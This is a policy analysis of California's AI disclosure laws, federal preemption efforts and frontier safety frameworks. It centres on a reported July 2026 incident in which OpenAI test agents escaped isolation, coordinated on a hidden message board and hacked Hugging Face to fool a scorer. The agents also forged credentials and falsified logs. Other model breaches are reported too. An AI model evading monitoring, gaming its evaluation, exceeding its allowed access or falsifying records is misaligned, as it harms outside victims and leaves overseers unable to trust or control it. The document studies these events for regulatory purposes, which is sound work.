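Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 on March 4, 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry instead of showing what was special about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which probably weakened xAI's case. Bernal ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional.

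xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University that might have been expected to side with the speaker, filed a brief for the state on the First Amendment claim. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

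The climate ruling was only a partial victory for the state. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Companies can measure their operational and energy emissions fairly directly, but the blocked disclosures require estimates and judgments about the future. If the court treats AI the same way, rules on incident reports would be more likely to survive a challenge than rules on catastrophic risk assessments.

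### When disclosure takes property

Tobacco companies won the leading case on trade secrets. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring cigarette makers to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication could reduce public health risks. Philip Morris and its competitors sued, arguing that rivals would use the lists to copy their products.

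The Fifth Amendment bars government from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. The Court also held that a pesticide maker could not claim a taking if it had submitted data to register a product knowing that the government might publish it. Massachusetts relied on this second holding to argue that cigarette makers accepted disclosure by choosing to sell in the state.

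In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for New England rejected that argument and struck down the ingredient rules. The court reasoned that publishing the recipes would destroy their value as secrets, and that a state could not demand them in exchange for permission to sell a lawful product, because that permission was not a special favor.

Four years earlier, Minnesota's lawyers had obtained millions of pages from the same industry. Discovery in a lawsuit can obtain more than a disclosure law can, partly because a judge can order a company to produce a trade secret and then limit who sees it, while a statute that requires publication exposes the secret to everyone.

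*Reilly* doesn't bind courts in California, and SB 53 largely avoids the problem by allowing redactions. AB 2013 is more vulnerable. The exemptions Mondaq lists cover security tools, aircraft and national defense, but not trade secrets. AB 2013 also applies to systems released before the law existed, so their developers, unlike the pesticide maker in *Monsanto*, could not have known the terms in advance.

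### SB 53's strongest and weakest duties

The protections for whistleblowers look safest because they restrict how an employer treats its staff and don't require the company to say anything. The basic contents of a transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, are the kind of facts that *Zauderer* allows states to require. The ban on false statements should mostly survive, since the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading claims about a product. It is more vulnerable when applied to an executive's opinion about AI risk, given in an interview that doesn't promote a product.

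Incident reports are fairly safe from legal challenge. They describe events, they go to an office that keeps them confidential, and industries from aviation to medicine file similar ones. The deception category is an exception because the company must also assert that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which is a judgment it may not share.

The frontier AI framework and the published risk summaries are the most open to this challenge. A developer must state its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them, which resembles telling the Attorney General how it defines extremism. Opponents would add that experts disagree about whether these catastrophes are plausible.

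California could reasonably answer that a framework describes how a company tests and secures its own product, whereas the social media law concerned other people's political speech. Developers also choose their own thresholds, and could presumably write that they consider a given risk remote. A court could rule either way, although the skepticism xAI met in November is mildly encouraging for the state. If a court struck down the framework requirement, the duty to follow the framework would go too, and SB 53 would no longer make developers' voluntary promises enforceable.

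### What a president can do without Congress

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The Trump administration wants to preempt state AI laws, but the president can't do that by signing an order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Zhang and colleagues likewise write that state AI laws generally stand unless Congress acts.

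Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, works against state AI laws indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to sue over these laws, and it cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. It also directed the Commerce Department to list those laws within 90 days. The task force has been formed, but Commerce's list was among the parts that had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

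A lawsuit by the task force would need a constitutional argument. It could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers in other states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a different argument, that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. This would be hard to apply to SB 53 because no federal scheme covers the disclosure of catastrophic risk.

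Political pressure has worked better. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What Congress has tried

Congress could override SB 53 but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for preemption, proposing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development".

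Those proposals would mostly have removed state rules. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered in June, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but also required large developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. In a letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later, though he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

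Obernolte and Trahan then moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Anyone who wants company conduct exposed should take it seriously, because in several respects it is stronger than SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes these differences:

- Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control are reportable, with no mention of injury.
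- Large developers undergo an annual audit and publish the report, with redactions.
- The largest developers give a licensed outside assessor access to unredacted records at any time.
- Penalties reach $1 million per violation per day.
- The heavier duties depend partly on what a company spends on AI, so low revenue is less of an escape.

The bill also lets officials challenge a redaction in an assessor's report, which nobody can do under California's law. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, reports finding none of the earlier draft's whistleblower protections in the bill.

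In exchange, Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by Trahan's office, doesn't make clear whether "new" exempts laws already in force. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the sponsors evidently thought existing laws would be covered. California's whistleblower rules fall outside these three areas and would probably survive.

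The bill was still in committee when Democrats won both chambers in November. On November 19 Trahan published a new outline with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

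As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic version would then need the signature of a president who wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", because the new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Some of the pressure for a national law now comes from the industry, including OpenAI, which has called for mandatory national rules. But a law that set only minimum requirements might not give companies the single set of rules they want, because any state could still go further than Congress did. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident counts as "more protective".

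## Would the duty to report have caught the Hugging Face breach?

SB 53 had its first serious test while Congress was arguing over preemption. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Their conclusion was reasonable given the facts public at the time, but reports published sixteen days after they announced it make it much more debatable.

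### The breach

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent (a running copy of a model that uses software tools to do a task) was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many agents got online anyway, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

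Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior for METR and Redwood Research, within limits that OpenAI set. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

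The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody was injured. OpenAI has said it found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off OpenAI's alarm on July 19. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.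 OpenAI told the public on July 21.

OpenAI had by then missed several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put it. The company's own reports give the dates:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27 an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
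- On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

A day later agents were on the internet again.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. Unless an official interpreted catastrophic harm very loosely, only the deception category could apply to the breach. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed the breach against that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). They thought the breach might meet some of the conditions but doubted that it met them all. They had little information about the breach, and the August reports provide much more.

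The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks, and that nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that they had tried. The agents researched extensively how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Agents also altered some activity logs, though not the ones from which OpenAI drew its transcripts.

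OpenAI could argue that the agents were not trying to deceive it. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They wanted to fool a scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts, and the false entries were small tests that a reader would easily spot. But the statute refers to deceiving "the frontier developer", which is a company, and companies do much of their monitoring with software, so deceiving that software could count. In June, the agents also forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services, and forging credentials is plainly a way to deceive a security control.

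Based on the August evidence, the breach probably involved deception of the developer. The definition does not require malice, so it makes little difference that OpenAI said early on, according to Fortune (2026), that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill in a closed environment and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. That seems right. The exclusion better fits an April case described by KQED, in which a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off system, and it succeeded. KQED writes that California's law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's text doesn't go that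 far. And the exclusion can't cover the May events, when the agents were training on ordinary tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

The last condition, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accepted that better hacking makes an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties. However, the statutory definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI itself has called the breach a "warning shot" for the world. In its technical report, it describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and warns that outside attackers will soon use such groups deliberately.

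The statute requires that the model deceive its developer "in a manner that" demonstrates the added risk. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the faked log entries were minor and that people were alarmed by the hacking instead. An official who wanted a report could respond that the forged credentials were deceptive and also gave agents control of an internal service. Neither argument is clearly better, and a company that can choose between them will usually choose the one that lets it avoid reporting.

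Arnold and Llerena also object to the category as a whole, because a company often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive until it has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to let officials know there is something to investigate. METR has proposed that after an incident, independent researchers examine whether the model was deceptive, among other questions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A company might use this to put off California's 15-day deadline.

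### The hearing of August 10

At an August 10 hearing on AI and cybersecurity, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told two California Assembly committees that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local reported his conclusion but not which condition he thought the breach failed to meet. When he spoke, METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings about concealment.

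The background paper given to legislators for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), says that SB 53 requires reports of incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out deception, the only category that could have applied to the breach.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a hearing transcript, records the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" and that the definition of an incident left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she may have meant the amount of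 computing that makes a model a frontier model, in which case the law at first applied to nobody.

If a model falls below the computing threshold, its developer has no duty to report what it does, however much damage it causes. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the committees that one of the models in her company's own break-ins was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the threshold should be lowered.

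John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told Bauer-Kahan that he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the breach while the company was finishing its investigation. OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack 21 days earlier. If California's 15-day reporting deadline ran from that discovery, any report was due on August 4, and nearly a week later the company would not say publicly whether the breach qualified as a reportable incident.

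Cal OES later defended its position to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is fair as a general principle, since AI companies suffer phishing and stolen passwords like everyone else, and Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow definition. But here the AI company's own models carried out the attack. Judging by public incidents, a category limited to models that break into other organizations' systems would have produced only a handful of reports in 2026.

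### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Counting from July 20, a first report was due on July 25.

The AI Act's exclusion for research and testing before release might have removed this duty, because an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the attacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it, and OpenAI's technical report says that one GPT-5.6 agent copied part of a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. OpenAI could argue that the version under test, which had reduced safeguards, was not the version it had released. That argument looks weak, because the duties apply to the model rather than to one configuration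 of it.

So if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market, OpenAI probably had to report its part in the breach. The European Commission could not yet have fined the company for failing to report, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2. OpenAI may well have filed a report without the public knowing, since the AI Office would have kept it confidential. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED does not name any of them.

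### Who disclosed the other incidents

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents in 2026 in which developers' own models acted outside their limits. A dash in the table below marks a date or delay that press and company accounts do not establish. The last column gives an unofficial judgment of how the rules apply to the published facts, except where Cal OES has stated a position.

| Event | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it | Developer's delay | Duty to report to government |
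|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a message board and reach the internet during training | Late May | August 5 | OpenAI | About 10 weeks | California: unlikely |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | – | Early September | Reuters | – | California: no. EU: possible |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes isolation and posts to GitHub | – | July 20 | OpenAI | – | California: unlikely |
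| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 (breach), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 day | California: Cal OES says no, but debatable. EU: probable |
| Anthropic models get into three organizations' systems | After July 21 | July 30 | Anthropic | 9 days at most | California: no. EU: possible |
| Meta's AI gains unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems | – | Soon after July 21 | Meta | – | California: no. EU: unclear, as Meta has not signed the Code |

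OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face breach one day after it realized that its agents were the attackers. By then, eight weeks had passed since late May, when its staff first saw the behavior that led to the attack. OpenAI did not publicly describe the message board until August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune.

Anthropic's incidents show that a model can carry out a breach without deceiving its developer. Guru said that Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but that an outside contractor had mistakenly left the connection open. Claude noticed the connection and broke into three real organizations whose names resembled those of the test's fictional targets. It had neither escaped nor hidden anything from Anthropic, so the deception category doesn't cover what happened.

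Most of these disclosures were voluntary, which is some evidence that developers will own up without a law, but the order of events weakens it. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in their evidence, so they might soon have traced the attack themselves. Anthropic searched 141,000 of its test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure and found its own incidents only then. The German case had no such prompt, and it stayed out of the news until Reuters reported it more than three months later. In July, KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. At that point, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed nothing similar, though Meta made a similar disclosure soon afterwards.

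### What an earlier report could have changed

California would have learned very little from a report about the breach itself, because by August 4 OpenAI had already published more than the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would really need to know, including how hard the isolation was to escape, whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it warned the victims, and when it meant to restart testing. On August 26, OpenAI answered the question about earlier incidents at length in a 37-page technical report, which no state law required.

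A report about the warnings would have been much more useful. Suppose SB 53 had required a report whenever agents got past a developer's limits, whether or not anyone was harmed. If OpenAI had counted 15 days from late May, California would have received the report around June 10, a month before the attack. If it had counted from the June 27 alert, the deadline would have been July 12, when the attack was already under way. Under New York's 72-hour rule, a report on the same alert would have been due by June 30.

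Cal OES has no power to stop a test, so it might not have acted on a report. The duty to report could have had a greater effect inside OpenAI. The company says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents could lead to, although other staff had seen the board in May and June. A legal deadline would have given one of those employees a reason to tell a lawyer or an executive, who might have asked why the tests were still running. This is speculative, but the failure OpenAI describes is largely that information didn't reach the right people.

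SB 53 already gave companies a way to report this kind of information, in the quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summary covers only risks that a company has assessed, and OpenAI said it had not yet understood the implications of what its staff had seen.

### Proposals to widen the trigger

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI would count only cases in which a model might get past another organization's security and expose the organization's confidential data. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout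 a model's development.

The Hugging Face breach easily fits that definition, and nobody would have to prove deception or injury. The warnings fit it less well. Agents took over an internal service in June, but the security controls they bypassed were OpenAI's own. In May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a page on Hugging Face, which comes closer, but OpenAI may not have known about that at the time. The hijacking of the German website would count only if it put confidential information at risk. The Next Web describes the request as one for a duty to monitor, which would help the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

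Accounts differ on how far OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The Next Web's headline and opening lines say that the company once fought the bill. Later, the article says that OpenAI fought SB 1047 hard, but says only that it did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom never mentioned SB 53 by name. In it, OpenAI asked for state rules that matched federal and international ones, and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation. Diario TI therefore sees a change of emphasis rather than a reversal of documented opposition.

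That is probably the fairest description of the public record. But the letter about the cost of state AI rules reached the governor weeks before he had to decide on one, so it was hardly neutral. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode sponsored the bill, found OpenAI's claim to have supported it "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to many policymakers.

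Arnold and Llerena would go much further than OpenAI. They want developers to report theft of a model and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of other events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, because the event was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. Developers would still have to report deception, but an event could require a report without it. These rules would have covered the compromise that OpenAI found on July 5 and probably what its staff saw in May.

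The difficulty is that a developer would have to judge which of its own findings were surprising. Research on new models constantly produces surprises, so a cautious company might send the state hundreds of reports while a less cautious one sent none. An Attorney General would struggle to prove that a company had recognized a finding as unexpected and failed to report it. Arnold and Llerena partly address this by proposing that a wide range of events require only a light report. Officials could ask for more where they needed it, and an agency could refine the list of events by rule as it learned what was useful. They would also let a company send a bare notice during an emergency and a full account later.

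The FRONTIER Act in Congress and the November recommendations in California would also widen the trigger for reporting. California Assembly's *SB 813* (2026), a committee analysis of a separate California bill from shortly before the breach, describes a plan for a state commission on AI safety standards. The commission could improve developers' practices but would not by itself require them to report more.

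From January, New York's law will use the same definition of an incident that Cal OES found too narrow for the Hugging Face breach. But DIGIT can add reporting requirements by rule, so New York may be able to act sooner than any legislature could.

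## Can outsiders tell whether a published framework is true and followed?

A large developer's safety framework stays on its website, so anyone can compare it with what the company does without waiting for an incident. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break a promise in that document. The first public accusation that a developer had done so came about six weeks after the law took effect.

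### OpenAI's ambiguous sentence

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets danger levels for models and the safeguards that go with each level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

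OpenAI had already given its answer in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". A reader could take it to mean that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and so didn't need the extra safeguards.

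That may be what the drafters meant. But OpenAI explained its reading in the same document that announced the model, and the Midas Project argued that the company should have cleared up any doubt beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Neither critic is neutral, since Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and OpenAI had served subpoenas on both Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as Fortune (2025) reported.

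Even if OpenAI's reading is right, outsiders can't tell whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and relied on substitute tests. Its spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the result. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers had seen the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence doesn't prove that the model reached the threshold for long-range autonomy, because OpenAI had not yet determined what that threshold was.

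If the stricter reading is right, OpenAI probably broke its framework. It conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore depends mostly on which reading of OpenAI's own wording is correct.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the complaint.

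As the dispute shows, SB 53 can hold a developer to a promise only as far as the promise is specific, and the developer decides how specific to be. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be. Requiring more detail would reduce disputes like this one, but it would also give companies more promises that they could break by accident.

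### Two more complaints

After the Hugging Face breach in July, Calvin and Johnston argued that one of OpenAI's internal models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the company's framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the framework requires certain safeguards at that level before development can continue. But OpenAI assigns the levels, and its critics could only compare public descriptions of the attack with the published definition of "Critical".

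In September the Midas Project made another accusation, this time about the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI had published in May. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, OpenAI is supposed to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, and the tiers determine which safeguards OpenAI must apply. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the missing assessments included those for loss of control.

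OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices correspond to regulators' requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no separate assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on whether the model obeys restrictions, contacts other agents without permission and evades monitoring. Readers can learn a good deal about loss of control from these chapters, but not which tier OpenAI chose or what safeguards that tier required.

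This complaint is easier to check than the first two, because anyone can search a published document for a missing rating. But an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the ratings or made them and kept them private. To decide whether OpenAI broke its framework, an official would first have to determine which of the two documents SB 53 makes binding.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has also had trouble finding out what happens inside OpenAI. When he sued the company over the breach in November, he said the true extent of its violations was "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

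### How vague the promises are

OpenAI's framework is not unusually vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

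The standard is demanding and comes partly from earlier work by one of the same researchers. But a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to impossible demands.

For SB 53, the wording of the frameworks matters more than their total scores. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

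They checked only whether a promise appeared in the text, and they did so before SB 53 took effect, so their scores are a baseline for measuring what the law has changed. OpenAI's later descriptions of its own rules have some of the same features. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group. In another post, OpenAI says its framework requires it to slow or stop work that would pose an "unacceptable" risk. An Attorney General would struggle to prove that a company had judged a risk unacceptable and gone ahead anyway.

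### How a company can withdraw a promise

A company can also change its framework. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 2.0 softened this to a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause on its own. Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments".

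SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's long public explanation of its change suggests that it complied.

The pause pledge may never have been binding under SB 53, though. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that its clause on updates follows the California statute almost word for word. If SB 53 covers only that document, it never covered the pledge, which is Anthropic's best-known safety promise. Anthropic has also removed the first three versions of the compliance framework from its website, so readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the earlier texts.

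Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards without revising the framework. Since its second version, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. This change, which OpenAI announced, means the company might still be following its framework if it weakens a safeguard in response to a competitor's release.

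### Changes that readers aren't told about

Zhu also measured how much a reader can learn about revisions to a framework from the company's own account of them. He collected the public frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. He then checked whether the company's changelog or announcement identified each material change.

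Companies published accounts of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. Nothing in the accounts would lead a reader to 30% of these changes. For another 34%, the accounts mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They clearly described only about a third.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework, for example, ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of 86 material changes. It did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its danger thresholds in a revision that made one of them less precise. The threshold for AI that speeds up research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but it now refers only to "historical rates".

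When companies altered an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time. That share falls to slightly less than half of all changes when 173 new commitments are counted, so the 75% figure does not show that frameworks are simply shrinking.

Zhu found that companies' accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. That gap nearly disappears if a mention of the general subject counts as disclosure. Companies were therefore vaguer about weakenings, but not much more likely to leave them out entirely.

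The study also compares revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a published account | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes in those revisions | 153 | 239 |
| Changes that the account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |
| Changes that the account did not mention even in general terms | 23% | 35% |
| Share of altered commitments that companies weakened, removed or relocated (all twelve revisions) | 78% | 72% |

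The table shows no sign that the law has made revisions easier to follow. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made them harder to follow, and the two columns cover different sets of companies.

Another weakness is that no other person independently checked Zhu's coding. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round and for the reliability checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Agreement between coders was good on whether a change was material, but agreement between Zhu and two further Claude models on how clearly a company had announced the change was lower than researchers normally want. The main percentages changed by only a few points when these models did the coding, so the overall finding is probably sound even if the exact figures are not.

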